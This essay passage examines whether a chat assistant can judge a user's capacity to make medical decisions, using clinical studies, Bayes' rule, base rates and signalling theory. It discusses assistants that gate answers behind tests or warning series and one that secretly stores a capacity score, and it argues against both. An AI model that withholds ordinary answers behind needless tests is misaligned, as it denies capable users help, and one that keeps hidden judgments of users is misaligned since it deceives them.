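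### Whether people tell computers more

People sometimes reveal more when they think no other person is listening. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it.

Privacy can also affect what people report in surveys. In 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues reported that 5.5% of American teenage boys who heard the questions from a computer through headphones said they had had sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who filled in a paper form.

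This could help an assistant learn facts that people know but find embarrassing, such as having skipped their tablets for a month. Some patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study also said that AMIE was less intimidating than a clinical visit, but patients were less positive about its confidentiality and trustworthiness than about most other qualities. The surveys also could not affect the boys' treatment or alert their families. A user who thinks an assistant might do either has more reason to hold back. Greater openness also does not help with problems the user has never noticed.

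### When members of the public supply the facts

A model that can identify a medical condition from a full description may still fail to get the necessary facts from a user. In a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual sources.

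Participants often left out relevant details, and sometimes did not take up a correct suggestion from the model. However, they were describing invented problems, and these older models mostly responded to questions instead of interviewing the user. AMIE asked real patients about their own symptoms and got much better results. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that an assistant should ask for important facts rather than wait for the user to mention them.

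An April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* tested 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The models were weakest at the early stage of a case, when there was little information and many possible explanations. A capacity assessment in a chat often starts at that stage, because a user who seems muddled about a medicine might be ill, tired or confused by the leaflet.

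Systems designed for medical interviews can do better. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's lists of diagnoses were accurate early in the conversation. However, AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, so an assistant's growing confidence is not good evidence that it has asked enough. Nature's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a June press release, reports that AMIE and another system, MIRA, performed at least as well as physicians at managing patients' care. These results concern diagnosis and treatment, so they do not show how well either system would assess capacity.

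### How testing changes the evidence

Questions can also change who stays in the conversation. Suppose 30 of 1,000 users lack capacity for the decision they are discussing. An assistant starts testing everyone, and 40% of those without capacity leave, along with 10% of the others.

| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Share who lack capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who leave | 12 | 97 | 11% |
| Users who stay | 18 | 873 | 2% |

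With these invented rates, the users who stay look healthier than the original group, although driving the others away has helped nobody. Of those who leave, 89% have capacity, even though people without capacity are four times as likely to leave, so an assistant should not treat leaving as a sign of incapacity. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) gives clinicians similar advice about patients who refuse to cooperate with an assessment.

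No patient asked to end their chat with AMIE, which suggests that people will tolerate detailed questions about their health. But these patients received $25 or $50, had an upcoming appointment and knew that a doctor was watching. They were also describing symptoms, and had no reason to think that AMIE was judging their ability to make decisions.

Users who stay may change their answers. Someone who realises that the answer should mention strokes can look up the risks, ask another chatbot or copy a good answer from an online forum. Repeating the questions the next day makes this easier, because the user already knows them. An assistant can vary its examples, but an improved answer could still reflect real learning, coaching or recovery from an illness.

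An assistant can reduce these drawbacks by asking only questions that would also help the user. Asking "What worries you most about the tablets?" may reveal a misunderstanding, and it also helps the assistant give a more useful answer. Asking someone to name animals for a minute has no such benefit and would be hard to explain to a person who only wanted to know about bruising.

### Assessing people without telling them

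Sandip Talukdar argues in *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity* (2021) that assessing capacity has become so routine in psychiatric interviews in England that doctors may do it without the patient knowing.

One defence of assessing people's capacity without telling them is that doctors do not explain every step of a physical examination either. Talukdar replies that patients at least know that a doctor is examining their body. A finding of incapacity can also take away a person's right to decide, and someone who does not know about the assessment cannot easily challenge it.

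English judges have taken a similar view. In a case involving Wandsworth council, Mr Justice Hayden said that the assessor must explain the purpose and extent of an assessment to the person being assessed. He said that failing to do so was "probably fatal to any conclusion", or at least gravely undermined it.

Yet telling people can affect the assessment. Patients may feel insulted, become angry or refuse to continue, and their refusal may then strengthen the doctor's doubts. Talukdar suggests that the news could upset someone so much that they temporarily lose the ability to decide. But a doctor who withholds the explanation for that reason is relying on an untested prediction.

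Talukdar concludes that doctors should keep some discretion for now, with safeguards, while health services make sure all patients know that someone may assess their capacity. This compromise is reasonable for a hospital, but a chat service has less excuse for secrecy because it can tell every user in advance, so that no one feels singled out. An assistant can also give its reason when it asks a question, for example by saying, "I'd like to check that I explained this clearly." That reason is honest if the assistant uses the answer to improve its explanation, but it would be misleading if the service also stored a hidden score for the user's capacity.

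### Helping a clinician who has the other evidence

MacIntyre and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI should help clinicians assess capacity, not replace them. It could sort patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, so that clinicians know whom to assess more thoroughly. It could detect when a language barrier or a poor explanation may be causing a patient's difficulty, and suggest clearer material. It could also check for bias in doctors' requests for assessments, which disproportionately concern patients from marginalised groups.

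They also warn that a model trained on biased assessments could repeat the bias, and that clinicians may not be able to tell why it reached a conclusion. Their paper discusses possibilities but does not test a system. Some of its most ambitious ideas depend on medical records, facial expressions, tone of voice and vital signs, which a text-only assistant does not have.

Brodeur and colleagues' study shows how a simpler version could work. The clinic sent each AMIE transcript and summary to the clinician before the appointment. Clinicians completed a survey for 60 cases and had read the material in 44 of them. Of those 44, they found it helpful in 75% and thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In the other 16 cases, they had not had a chance to read the material, and even a good transcript is useful only if the right person reads it in time.

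For the person who wants to stop an anticoagulant, the assistant could offer to write a short note for their doctor. It would give the date, the user's explanation of the tablets, their reasons for stopping and any questions they could not answer. The user could read and correct it before deciding whether to send it. The note should contain the user's answers instead of a verdict on their capacity, because the doctor can check whether the heartbeat really returned to normal in March.

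## Limits that better questions do not remove

An assistant that asked excellent questions would still misjudge some users. Most alarms about a rare condition are false, no reader can distinguish users who write the same words, and a claim that is as easy to make falsely as truthfully is weak evidence when every user wants the same reply. Probability theory and economics give each problem an exact form, which shows when the problem goes away.

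### When incapacity is rare

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assistant checks conversations with a million users, 1% of whom lack capacity for the decision they are discussing. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the check flags 9,000 of the 10,000 users who lack capacity and 49,500 of the 990,000 who have it. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct.

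The same check's flags would be correct much more often on a hospital ward. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, estimated that 34% of medical patients and 45% of psychiatric patients lacked capacity. With a base rate of one third, a flag would raise the odds that a patient lacks capacity from 1:2 to 9:1, so 90% of flags would be correct.

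If 1% of users lack capacity, a test needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct. At 90% sensitivity, that requires a specificity of about 99.1%. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation has a likelihood ratio of 8.5, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would lack capacity.

These calculations assume that the check works equally well on a ward and in a chat, which is unlikely. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* reports that 52 of 195 patients on acute medical wards could not consent. Of these, 38 were unconscious, unable to communicate, or too impaired to recall their name or date of birth. Such patients are easy to identify on a ward but would rarely be typing to a chatbot, so the users who lack capacity are probably harder to detect.

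The problem shrinks when the assistant has a good reason to use a higher base rate. A user who mentions leaving hospital yesterday after a bout of delirium is more likely to lack capacity than a random member of the million. If a third of people in that situation lacked capacity, a flag would again be right 90% of the time. The assistant must not then also count the delirium as new evidence.

A classifier's percentage can hide the effect of the base rate. Suppose researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of people with and without capacity, and it gives a user a 95% probability of incapacity. Because the training odds were even, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If only 1% of users lack capacity, the same evidence gives a probability of 16%. Schnell (2026) makes the same point in *Who Wrote This?* about software that claims to detect AI-written essays.

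### The rates OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from that October for three kinds of warning sign. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from OpenAI's chief executive. Multiplying the percentages by that figure gives rough numbers of people. The last column applies the imaginary check from the million-conversation example to a condition as rare as each sign.

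| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 1.2% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 2.6% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 2.6% |

Some users fall into more than one category, so the rows can't be added together. The rates also depend on whether OpenAI counts users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate for users.

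OpenAI produced these estimates with its own detection methods, so they may include false alarms and leave out people the methods missed. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. It did not publish how accurate its methods are.

These figures do not measure how many users lack capacity. Many people with psychosis can make their own medical decisions. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review in which a median of 48% of people with schizophrenia and similar disorders could do so. Someone with dementia or a high fever, however, may lack capacity and show none of the three signs. The true rate of incapacity among chat users could therefore be above or below 0.07%, and there appears to be no published estimate. The 1% in the example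 is invented.

OpenAI also reported that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so this figure does not show how often they would agree about a user's capacity. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Ten related answers

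If one flag is too weak, an assistant might try to combine many small clues. Likelihood ratios multiply when the clues are independent, so ten answers to ordinary questions, each with a ratio of 2, would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That would raise the probability of incapacity from a base rate of 1% to 91%.

A user's answers count as separate evidence about capacity only if one vague answer does not make the next more likely, both among users with capacity and among users who lack it. This is rarely true in a chat. A user who is tired, in a hurry or writing in a second language may give ten vague answers for the same reason.

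Suppose 40% of users who lack capacity answer the first of ten questions vaguely, compared with 20% of those who have it. The value of the other nine answers depends on how often users in each group who answer the first question vaguely also answer the later ones vaguely.

| Users who were vague on every earlier question | Ratio for each later answer | Combined ratio for ten vague answers | Probability of incapacity, starting from 1% |
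|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% are vague again (independent) | 2 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 60% and 50% are vague again | 1.2 | About 10 | 9% |
| Everyone is vague again | 1 | 2 | 2% |

In the last row, the nine extra answers add nothing. Treating them as further evidence would be like the mistake in a well-known example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where a man who doubts a newspaper story buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the example.

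Computer systems have made the same error. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) tested software for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. One method wrongly treated related features as independent, so it counted the same evidence more than once and produced probabilities that were too extreme.

One cautious remedy is to count only one of two strongly related findings, as *Honey authenticity* suggests for laboratory tests of honey. This discards whatever the second finding adds, but it avoids false confidence. Evidence from different sources also helps, because a user's explanation of stroke risk and a pharmacy's record of collected prescriptions are less likely to mislead for the same reason than two explanations typed five minutes apart.

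Dependence between two questions can even help if each tends to detect the people the other misses. Suppose each question detects 60% of people who lack capacity. If the results are independent among those people, 84% of them will fail at least one question (1 − 0.4²). If both questions detect the same people, the figure stays at 60%, but if each tends to detect those the other misses, it could reach 100%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* sets out the general formulas. A question about memory and one about whether the user accepts their diagnosis might complement each other, but flagging everyone who fails either one would usually produce more false alarms than using one question alone.

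### When two kinds of user write the same words

Even an assistant that combined every answer correctly could use only the information in the transcript. Suppose two users write, "My heartbeat went back to normal in March, so I don't need the tablets." One is repeating what a cardiologist said, and the other has a delusion about being cured. If the rest of their messages also match, no psychiatrist or model can tell from the text which user has the delusion.

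Usually the two groups' messages overlap only partly. Total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible transcripts, of |P(transcript if the user has capacity) − P(transcript if the user lacks it)|

It is 0 if both groups produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. When the two groups are equally common, the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve is

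½ × (1 − TV)

To keep the calculation short, suppose each transcript contains only one of four possible answers to "Why do you want to stop your anticoagulant?" The percentages are invented.

| Answer | Users with capacity | Users who lack capacity | Difference | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares bruising with the risk of a stroke | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| "I just don't like taking tablets" | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
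| Talks about something else | 9% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| "The pharmacist is poisoning me" | 1% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 60% | 70% |

Half of 60% is 30%, so TV is 0.30 and the lowest possible error rate is 35%. For each answer, the best reader guesses the group that gives it more often and is wrong about the smaller share, shown in the last column. The smaller shares add up to 70%, and each group is half of the population, so the error rate is 35%. Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%.

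The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' writing also limits any yes-or-no check. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses the rule that a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.30, a check that wrongly flagged 5% of users with capacity could catch at most 35% of those without it. The check in the earlier example of a million conversations, with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, requires a TV of at least 0.85, so that example assumed that the two groups write very differently.

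The error rate formula treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and it changes when one group is rarer. If only 1% of users lack capacity, the probability of incapacity is about 13% even after the remark about poison (odds of 15 to 99). The reader who makes the fewest errors would then judge that everyone has capacity, which is wrong for only 1% of users but misses every person who lacks it. A low error rate is therefore a poor goal for an assistant when incapacity is this rare.

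The limit also assumes that the reader knows how often each group gives each answer. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* criticises earlier work on AI-written text for treating human writing as a single known distribution, when students from different backgrounds write differently. Chat users vary at least as much. An assistant that learned what confusion looks like from fluent English speakers may fall short of that limit with other users.

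A stronger model can get closer to the limit of what a transcript reveals about capacity, but it can't exceed that limit. Nobody has measured the limit, because that would require transcripts from many people whose capacity had been assessed in another way. A model may notice patterns in word choice that a psychiatrist would miss, so two transcripts that look alike to a person may still differ as evidence of capacity.

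New questions can lower the minimum error rate, but only if users with and without capacity answer them differently. Suppose the assistant also asks how a stroke would affect an ordinary week, and 80% of users with capacity give a sensible answer, compared with 50% of those without it. If this answer is independent of the first one within each group, TV rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and the minimum error rate falls from 35% to 29%. If 80% of both groups answered sensibly, the error rate would stay at 35%. Schnell adds that choosing each question based on the previous answers can only help the best possible reader, compared with following a fixed list of the same length.

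In theory, enough evidence can separate almost any two groups that differ. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) considers a feature that is more common in one group by a margin δ. A reader counts how often it appears in n independent samples and sets a threshold halfway between the two groups' rates. The chance of an error is then at most e^(−nδ²/2) for either group. With the 30-point gap in the first row of the table, 100 samples would lower this upper bound to about 1%.

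However, 100 messages from one user are not 100 independent samples. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) similarly warns against treating the words in a document as separate observations. In the invented figures, 20% of users who lack capacity can compare bruising with strokes. Many of them could probably do so again in their next 99 messages, so a longer conversation would not reveal their lack of capacity.

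Evidence from outside the chat, such as a letter from the cardiologist, can still break the tie.

### Claims that cost nothing

The table treats the answers as fixed, but users choose what to write partly to get the reply they want. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct downside for the sender, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages are believable with the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a company that has one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she will always claim to be able, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

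Suppose an assistant answers questions about stopping an anticoagulant directly if the user writes "I understand the risks", and otherwise gives a long series of warnings. Users with and without capacity both want the direct answer, so both will write the sentence, and it is no evidence of capacity (its likelihood ratio is 1). Rewording the question doesn't help, because both groups will learn what to write to get the direct answer.

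Changing how the assistant responds to the user's answer can help. If saying "I'm lost" leads to a shorter and clearer explanation, a confused user has a reason to say it. More generally, according to Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), messages that can be sent without penalty can carry information only if different kinds of sender want different responses.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two sides' interests partly match, the sender reveals only a broad category. Suppose users' clarity of mind is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the assistant matches its reply to its best estimate. Each user wants to seem 0.1 clearer than they are, and both sides dislike large misses much more than small ones. Users can then convey at most two distinct messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the assistant estimates each group's clarity at its average,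 0.15 or 0.65. A user at exactly 0.3 wants to seem to be at 0.4, which is halfway between these estimates, so they don't mind which message they send. Users below 0.3 prefer the lower message because the higher one exaggerates their clarity too much. The lower category shrinks as users want to seem clearer, and it disappears once they want to seem at least 0.25 clearer than they are.

Theorists have found exceptions in which talk is informative even though what the sender wants does not depend on the truth. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some of these exceptions no longer hold when the sender's preferences change slightly.

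People are also more honest than the simplest theory predicts. In 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 participants could lie for money, such as by misreporting a die roll that nobody else saw, they gave up on average about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If half of users who lack capacity admit they can't follow an explanation, and 5% of users with capacity say the same, the admission has a likelihood ratio for incapacity of 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05). "Yes, I follow" has a ratio of 0.53 (0.50 ÷ 0.95), so it is much weaker evidence of capacity than the admission is of incapacity.

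If people have some reason not to lie, such as guilt or the risk of discovery, their claims reveal part of the truth. In the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), nearly everyone exaggerates a little and the listener allows for it. The strongest claims are the least informative, because many different people make them. By that reasoning, "I understand perfectly" should be less informative than "I understand most of it, but not the part about bleeding."

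All these models assume that senders know the truth about themselves, which a user with anosognosia does not.

### Tasks that are harder for some people

A signal can be more informative than a claim if it is harder for some people to send than for others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) gives an example with two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Education of level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching, so the employer can identify them by their education even if it teaches them nothing.

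In a chat, an assistant could ask users to work out what to do after a bump on the head while taking an anticoagulant before it gives them a direct answer. Suppose that answer is worth ten minutes' effort to every user. If the task takes people with capacity five minutes and people without it twenty, only those with capacity will finish it. Even a small difference in burden can help. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that messages in its model carry no information when sending them is no burden, and some when it burdens one type of sender slightly more than the other.

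A demanding written task can help show whether a user has capacity only if the effort it takes depends on capacity, and in a chat that effort often depends on something else. A user with dyslexia may need twenty minutes for the task and give up, though they have capacity. Someone in a manic episode may enjoy writing ten paragraphs, so a long answer could take them less effort than it takes a healthy user. If another chatbot can write the answer in seconds, the task takes everyone little effort and can't distinguish users who have capacity from those who don't.

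Signals can also leave everyone worse off. If Spence's two groups are equally large and the employer ignores education, every worker earns 1.5. If the employer requires an education level of 1.2, the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.6 on education and keep 1.4, while the others earn 1. An assistant that made every user pass a test before answering could do the same, since users with capacity would lose time and the rest would get no answer.

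Some tasks are close to impossible to fake. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove their skill by playing well. In theory, if everyone can provide such proof without effort or expense and has no other reason to refuse, a refusal is also informative. The best pianists play, so listeners assume that anyone who refuses is less skilled. The next best then have a reason to play too, and so on down to the worst. An assistant should not apply this reasoning to a user who declines a test or won't share a doctor's letter, because many users have no letter or want to keep it private.
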